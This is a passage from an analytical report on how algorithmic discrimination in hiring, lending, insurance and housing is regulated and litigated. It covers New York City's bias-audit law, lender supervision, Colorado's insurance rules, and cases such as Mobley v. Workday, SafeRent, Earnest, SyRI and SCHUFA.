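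The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. The department had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 names came from lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review covered only companies that had already published something and could not show how many others were using a covered tool with no audit.

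The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It received very few complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance because most test calls were misrouted and many applicants would not have known that software had scored them.

The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, staff training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to pursue all the possible violations that the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt note that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative,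 although Wright and colleagues had read it as not allowing this.

Enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

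These steps add capacity, but the city must divide it among hiring tools, personalised pricing, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. The city does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 by early December 2026.

### What a better law could repair

The law's definition of a covered system would be the easiest part to fix by legislation. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. An outsider could then tell whether the law applied by finding out what software a company had bought. The drawback is that employers would lose a reason to give the software less influence over decisions, which some may now be doing to avoid an audit.

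Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish every audit in one place. This would make it much harder to withdraw or overwrite a bad result. But a register would do little under the present definition, because an employer that considers itself exempt would have no reason to register.

A legislature could also fix much of what is wrong with the measurement. It could require impact ratios at the cut-offs employers actually use, each employer's own figures alongside the pooled ones, and results for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. In the worked example, using the employer's actual cut-off would have revealed the ratio of 0.42. The employer would not need to collect anything new, though a vendor might have to release data. A city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, so a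 state or national law could compel them more effectively.

Under any statute, some applicants will decline to state their race, and some groups will be too small for a reliable ratio. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, so that a poor result has consequences. A minimum would have the drawbacks of fixed thresholds described earlier, so requiring employers to explain low ratios would be better.

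Enforcement is where better drafting would have helped least. Specifying what counts as one violation would make fines easier to predict, and a public register would reduce the need for complaints. But the city already had the authority to route calls correctly and to check published audits against its own rules. The state's auditors found the 17 possible violations in documents the department had already reviewed.

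## What lenders do under regular government inspection

US law lets bank regulators inspect lenders regularly, even when they don't suspect a violation, whereas New York's enforcement agency waited for complaints and received few. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned discrimination in lending since 1974, and lenders have relied on scoring formulas for most of that time, so they have probably been testing algorithms for bias longer than anyone else.

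### Supervision compared with complaints

Title VII enforcement nearly always begins when someone who believes an employer discriminated against them files a charge with the EEOC. The EEOC investigates, then either sues or lets the person sue. This works well when the victim can see what happened, such as when a manager insults them. But an applicant rejected by software sees only their own result and doesn't know how the software treated everyone else.

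Borrowers can complain and sue, but regulators such as the CFPB can also send examiners to a lender's offices to look for evidence of discrimination, even if nobody outside the lender has noticed a pattern. This practice is called supervision. If the examiners find a weakness, they tell the lender to fix it, and a lender that doesn't may face formal enforcement.

Until 2025, examiners used these visits to ask about models. Leslie Sowers, a lawyer who advises banks, said examiners wanted to know whether banks were testing the outcomes of AI lending models (Alix, 2025, *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*). They strongly recommended testing to banks that were not doing it and expected banks to justify any difference between groups. In January 2025, three days before the change of administration, the CFPB published a report on its examinations of lenders' scoring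 models. Its examiners had found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants at credit card lenders (Orrick, 2025). The bureau expected lenders to search actively for less discriminatory alternatives, and industry lawyers in Troutman's *The FinReg Frontier* recall that it had also announced plans to run such searches on lenders' models itself.

Supervision is limited to companies that lend to consumers, and does not cover those that only sell credit scores to lenders. It is also confidential, which encourages lenders to be frank with examiners but prevents everyone else from learning what the lenders do.

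### Who took part in the interviews

For *The Fair Lending Model*, published in June 2026, Emily Black, Miranda Bogen, Logan Koepke and three co-authors interviewed 35 people about this hidden work. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for vendors or other outside firms, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. The researchers approached more than 100 people, starting with their own professional contacts and asking for referrals. The interviews lasted up to an hour, and the researchers promised not to identify the interviewees or their employers.

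A sample like this can show which practices exist and how the people doing the work explain them, but not how common each practice is. The researchers sought people with experience of testing for discrimination, so it is to be expected that everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for it. They interviewed nobody from small lenders or state regulators. Some participants may have flattered their employers, while others had left jobs in frustration and may have been too critical of theirs.

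For the same reasons, the interviews can't be compared directly with the finding that only 5% of employers in the New York study had posted a bias audit, since some of the other employers may not have needed one.

### From reviewing variables to searching for models

Participants described similar stages, though the details varied widely. A lender first rates each model by risk. Models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve loans or set prices, get the most thorough review.

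Staff then examine the input variables, mainly to prevent disparate treatment. They remove protected characteristics and obvious proxies, ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and measure how strongly it correlates with a protected characteristic. A former regulator said lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. On these lists, models may not use red variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. This review can catch an obvious proxy, but it is poor at catching weak proxies that matter only in combination.

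The riskiest models also undergo tests for disparate impact. Lenders calculate either impact ratios or the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores. They usually estimate race from names and addresses, a method that spread after the CFPB described it in a 2014 paper. The law lets lenders ask borrowers about race to test for discrimination, but because regulators accepted the estimates, lenders had little reason to collect better data.

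One lawyer's employer used a weaker test. It compared the default rate a model predicted for each group with that group's past default rate, and considered the model low risk if it did not widen the gap between groups. A model can pass this test and still refuse reliable Black borrowers more often than reliable white ones. If earlier lenders caused some of the defaults by charging Black customers higher interest, the test would also accept those defaults as part of the baseline.

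When a model shows a disparity, most of the lenders described in the interviews try removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. Suppose a lender does this and measures ranking accuracy each time, meaning the chance that the model scores a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults.

| Variables removed | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Impact ratio | Ranking accuracy |
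|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| Length of credit history | 60% | 46% | 0.77 | 0.742 |
| Type of shops used | 60% | 46% | 0.77 | 0.749 |
| Neighbourhood income | 60% | 46% | 0.77 | 0.749 |
| Shops and neighbourhood together | 60% | 51% | 0.85 | 0.746 |

Removing only the shops variable or only the neighbourhood variable achieves little, because the two contain much of the same information. Removing both works, but a lender that drops one variable at a time never tries that. With 30 variables, this method tests 30 alternatives, while there are about a billion possible combinations. Several participants said the method no longer worked for complex models, but it was the main or only method that many participants discussed.

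A few lenders ran the much wider searches mentioned earlier, training thousands of models with different variables and settings and accepting a 1% to 2% loss of performance. One engineer's legal department allowed such a search because the company used demographic data only to compare finished models. Another engineer's company went further and used a neural network method to remove bias during training, which the engineer found far more effective than dropping variables.

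### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Participants mostly attributed this work to regulators. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review", and that the team worried more about examinations than lawsuits because examinations happened all the time. The lender documented its searches for fairer models mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Fair lending staff also used news of other companies' enforcement settlements to argue for higher standards.

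A lender may reasonably ignore the small chance that a rejected borrower will discover a disparity, hire an expert and sue, but it can't ignore an examiner who will probably ask about the model on the next visit. Another lawyer pointed out that testing when the law doesn't require it can even increase a company's risk, because the results might become evidence against it. Under regular supervision, failing to test is a problem too.

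Examiners' expectations also limited what lenders did. According to one engineer, lenders mostly tested by race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics, including age. Regulators seemed satisfied, so lenders had little interest in working out how to test for the rest. Data on some characteristics, such as disability, are also much harder to obtain. Two engineers noted that the more groups a lender considers, the harder it becomes to reduce every gap at once.

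### What kept lenders from using fairer models

Finding a fairer model did not mean that the lender would use it. Fair lending teams gave advice, and executives could reject it if they thought the legal risk was worth taking. The executives' side of the business usually also decided how much performance a fairer model could lose and still count as an alternative.

Many lenders would accept almost no loss of accuracy. In the table, removing two variables lowers ranking accuracy from 0.750 to 0.746, or by about 0.5%. A lender with a 1% tolerance could adopt the new model, but a former regulator described several companies that tolerated no loss. One participant thought this inconsistent, because lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% in ordinary use before they retrain it. The comparison supports this view but doesn't prove it, because retraining costs money, and a lender might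 tolerate a gradual decline yet still not choose a model that is less accurate from the start.

The online lender Upstart had the same dispute in public. Under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups, the law firm Relman Colfax led an independent review of Upstart's model. The reviewers found no variables that acted as close proxies for protected groups, but they did find lower approval rates for Black applicants. They also identified an alternative model that they believed would probably narrow the gap. Upstart accepted nearly all their other recommendations but rejected this model as too inaccurate, according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI*. Upstart offered its own alternative, but the reviewers did not verify its benefits.

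The reviewers had wanted Upstart to allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform, but the two sides never agreed. If the accuracy of the invented model could plausibly be anywhere from 0.742 to 0.758 on new borrowers, a measured fall to 0.746 may make no practical difference. Allowing for uncertainty seems better than insisting on no loss, but someone still has to decide how much to allow.

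No regulator had set a numerical tolerance, and several participants wanted one. Without guidance, some companies tried better methods, while others did as little as they thought an examiner would accept. One lawyer's employer often did not test models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change. An official tolerance of 1% would have forced the strictest companies to consider more alternatives, but it might also have encouraged the most ambitious ones to stop at 1%.

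Many lenders also separated the people who built models from those who had demographic data, to prevent anyone from putting race into a model. Some model builders could not see the test results. They would learn that a model had failed, change something and send it back without knowing whether the change was likely to help. Some engineers found this so frustrating that they left.

One lender gave its model builders a tool that estimated bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could use it. It feared that someone who ran 150 versions of a model could infer the demographic information. Other companies were starting to let one team build the best model first and then test it for disparities. The rule that a model must not use race does not prevent builders from knowing the model's effects, but lenders were reluctant to change an arrangement that examiners had accepted.

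### Whether testing reduced discrimination

The interviews are good evidence that supervision leads lenders to test, but they do not show how much discrimination the testing prevented. The researchers did not measure approval rates before and after lenders corrected their models, or compare supervised lenders with similar companies that nobody examined.

Lenders evidently did some of the testing to satisfy regulators. Participants described memos, written for regulators, that listed a model's variables, its performance, the disparities found and the reasons for rejecting any fairer alternative. One engineer who had also been a regulator saw a large gap between showing that a lender had tried to find a better model and wanting to find one. These memos are still useful because an examiner can challenge the reasons in them, but a lender can produce many of them without changing who gets a loan.

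In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators argued that lending discrimination often goes undetected without independent analysis, and that regulators' compliance requirements had uncovered most cases. The senators were objecting to the end of disparate impact examinations, so they had a reason to emphasise the value of those examinations. Even if they are right, uncovering more cases does not necessarily reduce discrimination.

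A researcher measuring the reduction would need to know how often tests found a disparity, how often the lender adopted a fairer model and what happened to approvals afterwards. Most of that information is in confidential files. Mortgage lenders must publish data on individual loans, so outsiders can follow racial gaps in mortgages over time, but the data do not show when a lender changed its model. Regulators could publish anonymous totals without exposing any company's secrets.

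### Colorado's insurance law without a test

One participant who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there, and thought insurers would do it only if required. Colorado passed a law to require it in 2021. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) cover data such as credit scores, shopping habits and education, along with the models that use them. An insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of the data meets three conditions:

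1. The data or model correlates with a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability.
2. Using it produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
3. The negative outcome exceeds what the insurer's losses and costs, or another reasonable connection to the insurance practice, would explain.

If a model set premiums 12% higher for Black drivers and their expected claims justified only 5%, the remaining 7% would probably be unfair. The law required the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for how insurers could show they had tested for this. It also let the commissioner examine any insurer's models, so Colorado insurers faced both a duty to test and something like the supervision that had worked on lenders.

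In 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance adopted a rule that required life insurers to set up oversight committees, keep an inventory of models, document any tests and report every year. The rule covered only race, although the statute protects eight other characteristics. A separate testing rule that the Division drafted that year, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race, then test approvals, premiums and individual variables. InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* reported that the life insurers' trade association called Colorado's draft rules "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable. In 2024 the association submitted its own version of the testing rule.

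The Colorado Division of Insurance never adopted the draft. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division excused life insurers from describing their testing in the annual reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but said it would expect the descriptions after that. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the Division extended the exemption in June 2026 until testing rules exist, and also applied it to car and health insurers, which had come under the oversight rule in October 2025.

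That expansion of the oversight rule also weakened it. The 2023 version required insurers to correct unfair discrimination "if detected". The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires them to correct it if they detect it through testing requirements that the Division has established, and the Division had not established any by June 2026. The statute still generally bans unfair discrimination, but an insurer could argue that the rule does not yet require it to correct anything.

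There is therefore very little evidence of compliance. Insurers may be testing voluntarily, but the law keeps their filings secret, even from people who sue. The Division can publish anonymous or combined data, which would show how many insurers had tested and what they found.

Colorado's experience with insurers suggests that waiting for clear standards, which lenders complained they lacked, can delay testing. Examiners asked lenders about testing without ever settling on a metric, and lenders produced tests of uneven quality. Colorado tried to settle the method first, and five years after passing its law it still had no required test to examine. It would have done better to require insurers to report whatever tests they used, then to publish the combined results and standardise the methods later. Connecticut may soon face the same choice, since it has proposed ongoing testing of insurers'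 AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

### What remains of lenders' testing

Two federal bank regulators stopped examining lenders for disparate impact in 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July to stop looking for it. Under OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025), they may not request or review a bank's own analysis of the subject. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation removed disparate impact from its examinations in August. The Federal Reserve had made no similar announcement by early September 2025, according to Alix. The CFPB stopped relying on statistical evidence alone before it changed Regulation B. The Federal Trade Commission had also ended disparate impact enforcement by August 2026, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like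 CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

If lenders did this work because of examinations, they should now do less of it. They seem most likely to keep reviewing variables, because that is cheap and federal examiners still look for disparate treatment. They are more likely to stop searching for fairer models, because the searches cost more and may involve racial data, and the federal examiners for whom lenders documented them no longer ask to see the results.

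Advisers to banks expected a smaller change. Richard Andreano, a mortgage lawyer, told Alix that banks were generally keeping their policies because some states would still enforce the law and a future administration might too. Mark Wuchte, a risk consultant, thought most would keep monitoring and testing, though some might do it less rigorously. Both are paid to advise banks on such matters, and both spoke in 2025, before the change to Regulation B. There appears to be no later survey of what lenders do.

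Banks can react quickly when they expect policy to change. *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) reports that some banks closed special lending programmes meant to redress discrimination before regulators banned them in August 2026. Banks may have less reason to stop testing their models for bias. The lending programmes were public and had become a legal risk, but a bank can test its models privately, and it still needs to know whether it could lose a discrimination case over mortgages or under state law.

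States could replace some of the lost supervision. Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state step up its enforcement of lending and housing discrimination law. But to give lenders the same reason to test, a state would need examiners who visit regularly and understand models, as well as lawyers who can sue after something goes wrong.

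## What lawsuits and regulators' cases have achieved

Examiners inspect few companies outside banking, so a biased system usually comes to light only when somebody sues or complains to a regulator. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) studied 15 such actions in the United States. They searched two legal databases for documents that mentioned algorithms at least three times and linked them to discrimination or bias. The search returned 88 results, including duplicates, and they discarded those in which the algorithm or the discrimination was incidental. Because legal databases miss many trial-court and agency files, the researchers also searched the web and government sites.

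The 15 cases include private lawsuits, actions brought by regulators, and complaints asking a regulator to act. In May 2025 the study listed seven as settled, although its text describes one, a mortgage case against Navy Federal Credit Union, as ongoing. Five were pending, one was closed, and a court had dismissed another. In the remaining case, New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card and found no unlawful discrimination.

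The evidence depended on what the complainants could obtain. The online tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected an applicant, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a later birth date. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company paid $365,000 to settle in 2023. Two applications that differed only in birth date were enough to expose a strict age cutoff, but they would reveal little about a model that changes applicants' chances by a few percentage points.

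The borrowers who sued Navy Federal relied on the loan data that mortgage lenders must publish. New York's regulator could demand the Apple Card's records, so it ran regressions on applications and found the reasons for each complainant's result. The Federal Trade Commission reported in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that face recognition had produced over 900 alerts in five days from one stored photograph. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years.

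Chien and colleagues identify five gaps between what researchers offer and what these cases need:

1. Finding an equally accurate, less discriminatory model. Homeowners suing State Farm over software that screens claims for fraud have asked whether one exists, but investigators lack efficient ways to search.
2. Tracing bias through a chain of systems. A credit score shaped by past discrimination may feed into a tenant score, an insurance price and a hiring decision.
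3. Measuring disparate impact. Courts want a gap that is statistically significant, large enough to matter and caused by the practice in question, which is difficult to show when the system keeps changing.
4. Working with incomplete information. Companies may keep poor records or withhold them, while most fairness methods assume that the auditor has everything.
5. Missing data on protected groups. The insurer Allstate had no record of its customers' race, so it could not notify the people covered by a settlement over racially unequal premiums.

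Researchers have made progress on the first and last of these, with the model searches and methods of inferring race described earlier. The fourth is probably the most serious, because none of those methods helps a claimant who cannot get the records.

### Suing the company that makes the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

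US employment law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support treating Workday as any of these. Mobley added more detail to it, and Epstein Becker Green reported that the EEOC filed a brief supporting him, which argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent.

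Judge Rita Lin accepted half of that argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She rejected the employment agency claim because such agencies find candidates for employers, whereas Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she held that an employer that delegates a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, makes the recipient its agent, and that the agent can be liable as an employer whether it uses people or software to do the work.

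The judge contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire, so its maker is not an agent. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, recommends some candidates and rejects others.

Lin was also concerned that, without liability for agents, applicants could hold no one to account for some intentional discrimination. She imagined a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling its customers. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would not be liable for intentional discrimination unless it knew what the tool did.

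The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. His case therefore depends on disparate impact, the doctrine that the Justice Department wants to narrow.

A federal court in Connecticut reached a different result on a vendor's liability after a full trial. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move into her flat, but CoreLogic's screening tool, CrimSAFE, reported a disqualifying criminal record. In 2023 the trial judge held that the Fair Housing Act did not make CoreLogic liable, because the landlord had set the criteria and made the decision. An appeal was pending in May 2025. The two rulings may be consistent, since a filter that applies a landlord's own criteria resembles Lin's spreadsheet. They suggest that a vendor's liability will often depend on how its customers set up the product.

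### What a hundred rejections can prove

At this early stage, Mobley only had to make a plausible case. Lin accepted that Mobley's unbroken run of rejections across many industries could support an inference that the software was screening people out by race, age or disability. The late-night rejections suggested that no person had read his applications.

How much such a run proves depends on how often qualified applicants normally get through. If each application had a 5% chance and the results were independent, 100 failures in a row would happen 0.6% of the time. With a 2% chance, that rises to 13%. Real results are not independent, because the same weakness in a résumé can put off every employer.

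When many people apply for jobs, some will be rejected every time by chance. If 100,000 people each sent 100 applications, each with a 5% chance of success, about 590 people would get only rejections, and some of them might reasonably suspect discrimination. Mobley's record of rejections was a good reason to let him look for evidence, but to win he needs to show how the software treated other people.

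### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people over 40 to join his age claim. This is a collective action, which people must opt into, unlike a class action, which covers everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

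Workday objected that employers can turn off its AI features and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin replied that the main question, whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, was the same for all of them. People who want the court to stop a practice need only show that it made them compete on unequal terms, not that they would have got the job. Their qualifications could still affect any claim for damages.

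The court applied a low standard, asking little more than whether the allegations were plausible, and the only immediate effect of its ruling was to let the applicants' lawyers notify others. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin answered that a company could not avoid notification just because it was accused of discriminating against so many people.

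Her order also describes the evidence a vendor may hold. Workday stores applicants' data, can see which customers have turned on AI features, and can look up the scores if the customers consent. Its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' personal data except under a court order. Workday's lawyer could not confirm what the data revealed about age, but Lin expected that graduation years would often serve as a substitute for it.

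In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to people screened by HiredScore, a product from a company Workday had acquired. In December, almost three years after Mobley sued, the court approved a plan for notifying applicants.

### The dispute over proof in 2026

Elletson (2026), in *Judge Questions If Workers' Attys Can Handle AI Bias Class*, reported that Lin said evidence indicated the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reported that the lawyers denied unreasonable delay and said they were in talks with the AARP Foundation, a charity for older Americans, and other firms about joining the case. A nationwide case against a large software company takes far more work than a dispute over one job.

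The age claim also faces a legal obstacle. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagrees. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the two sides were disputing whether an appeals court should review the question before the case continued.

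On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the applicants' claims under California law, ruling that Workday's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. At an earlier hearing she had called the company's argument "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The ruling gives the applicants another way to pursue their case if federal courts narrow disparate impact law, and it may encourage people outside California to sue the many software companies based there under its laws.

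By September the applicants were also seeking class status, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The proposed nationwide classes allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes its main arguments:

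- The case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data. Customers turn them on and configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject.
- For the overwhelming majority of people in the collective, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- The applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it, and would not give an opinion on causation.
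- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

If those counts are right, more than four-fifths of the employers in the applicants' statements were not using the features the applicants blame. That would be a serious problem for the collective, because its members must show that the AI assessed them.

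The comparison of outcomes is much weaker evidence that the software is fair. People join a lawsuit because employers rejected or ignored them, so their experiences will look alike whether or not the software is biased. A better test would compare older and younger applicants, as in this invented example:

| | Over 40, advanced | Under 40, advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 10% | 12% | 0.83 |
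| Feature on | 7% | 12% | 0.58 |

Older applicants do much worse when the feature is on, but statements from rejected people would sound the same in both rows because employers reject at least 90% of older applicants either way. A careful expert would also compare the same employers before and after they turned the feature on, because employers that choose it may differ from those that don't.

That test requires ages or a substitute, such as graduation years. If the applicants' lawyers never obtained or used graduation years, the case may fail without anyone learning whether the software disadvantages older people.

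Workday's point about configuration makes its product look more like the spreadsheet. If every customer's version works differently, the applicants may have no single practice to challenge. They could sue the employers one at a time, but many employers have too few applicants for a useful test.

Workday has also told the press that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. That answers an accusation of disparate treatment, but not one of disparate impact.

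Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Two American settlements

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent a flat using a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid most of her rent. The management company rejected her because of her low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, and told her it did not accept appeals. She and other applicants sued SafeRent in 2022 under the Fair Housing Act and state laws on discrimination and consumer protection.

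The plaintiffs argued that SafeRent's score relied on credit history but gave no weight to housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord a monthly payment. Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to hold vouchers and to have poor credit histories, so the omission affected them more. In 2023 the judge allowed the housing discrimination claim against SafeRent to proceed, even though the company owns no homes and signs no leases.

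SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.28 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years, it may not give landlords a score for applicants who use vouchers unless an independent civil rights or fair housing organisation has validated the score. This addresses the missing information about vouchers. But landlords can still consult a voucher holder's credit record, and SafeRent can still use credit history to score everyone else, including Black and Hispanic renters without vouchers.

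The Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025 under consumer protection and fair lending law. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. One model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Another rule automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Earnest denied the allegations.

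The settlement bars both practices. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models, test them for unfair disparities, document how it corrects any it finds, and report to the attorney general. Colorado's 2024 Act would have imposed similar duties on many companies, but the settlement binds only one lender. Its terms go further than SafeRent's because testing could reveal a problem that nobody had alleged.

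Neither company has published approval rates from before and after its settlement, so it is unclear how many more people received a home or a loan.

### European rulings on privacy and transparency

Courts in Europe have stopped or restricted automated systems without deciding whether the systems discriminated. In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI combined records from government agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups, two writers and a trade union challenged the law that authorised it.

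The District Court of The Hague ruled for them in February 2020. It held that the law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because its safeguards were too weak for the degree of intrusion. The state would not reveal the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the people affected nor the court could check them. The judges warned that the system might treat poor people or immigrants as suspicious, but did not find that it had done so.

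The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The judgment was based on SyRI's weak safeguards, so it left the government free to try again with stronger ones. Parliament later passed a different law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, that allows agencies to pool data about suspected fraud and crime.

The bias was clearer in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to choose which benefit claims staff should check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Over the years, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error and demanded the money back, often driving families into debt.

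The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million the following year. It based the decision on data protection law, which requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and fairly. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents, and the government resigned in January 2021. The parents became entitled to at least €30,000 in compensation.

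The model caused only part of the harm. Officials and courts applied the rules in such a way that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. An unbiased model would have spread these demands differently between Dutch and foreign parents, but they would have been just as harsh.

The case against SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, was about transparency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

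The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the person would otherwise be unprotected, because the agency would owe no explanation and the lender would not know how the score worked. Lin's reasoning about software vendors was similar, although she was applying discrimination law.

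The woman did not allege discrimination, and the court did not compare any groups. The court left a German court to decide whether national law permitted SCHUFA's practice. The ruling helps someone who suspects bias indirectly, by giving them a basis for demanding an explanation from the company that produced the score.

### European findings of discrimination

A tribunal in Bologna found in December 2020 that the delivery company Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against riders. Its software ranked riders partly by whether they turned up for the shifts they had booked, and gave higher-ranked riders first choice of later shifts. It treated all missed shifts alike, so a rider who joined a strike could lose priority. The burden of proof had shifted to Deliveroo, so its failure to fully explain how the ranking worked counted against it. The tribunal ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the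 trade unions that had sued. The company had already stopped using the system.

Equality bodies have since examined job adverts on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness bought adverts in several countries, asked Facebook to show them to adults of both sexes, and checked who saw them. In the Netherlands, Facebook showed an advert for a receptionist almost entirely to women. Global Witness and women's organisations complained to the Dutch and French equality bodies in June 2023.

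In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex. The figures raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The institute said the company should have monitored its algorithm and prevented the skew. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It called the practice indirect discrimination and gave Meta, which disagreed, three months to report what it would do.

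Both bodies applied equal treatment law directly to a machine learning system, and neither needed access to Meta's code. But their findings are not binding, and neither could order Meta to change the system or pay a fine. Meta's US settlement set enforceable targets, though only for housing adverts.

### How well the cases worked

The cases differ in who exposed the problem, how long they took and what changed.

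| Case | Who exposed the problem | Time to outcome | Finding of discrimination | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Rejected applicant | Unfinished after 3 years 9 months | None yet | None ordered |
| SafeRent | Rejected applicants | 2½ years | None (settled) | No unvalidated scores for voucher holders |
| Earnest | State attorney general | Not public | None (settled) | Two practices barred, testing required |
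| SyRI | Campaigners and a union | Nearly 2 years | None (privacy ruling) | Ended |
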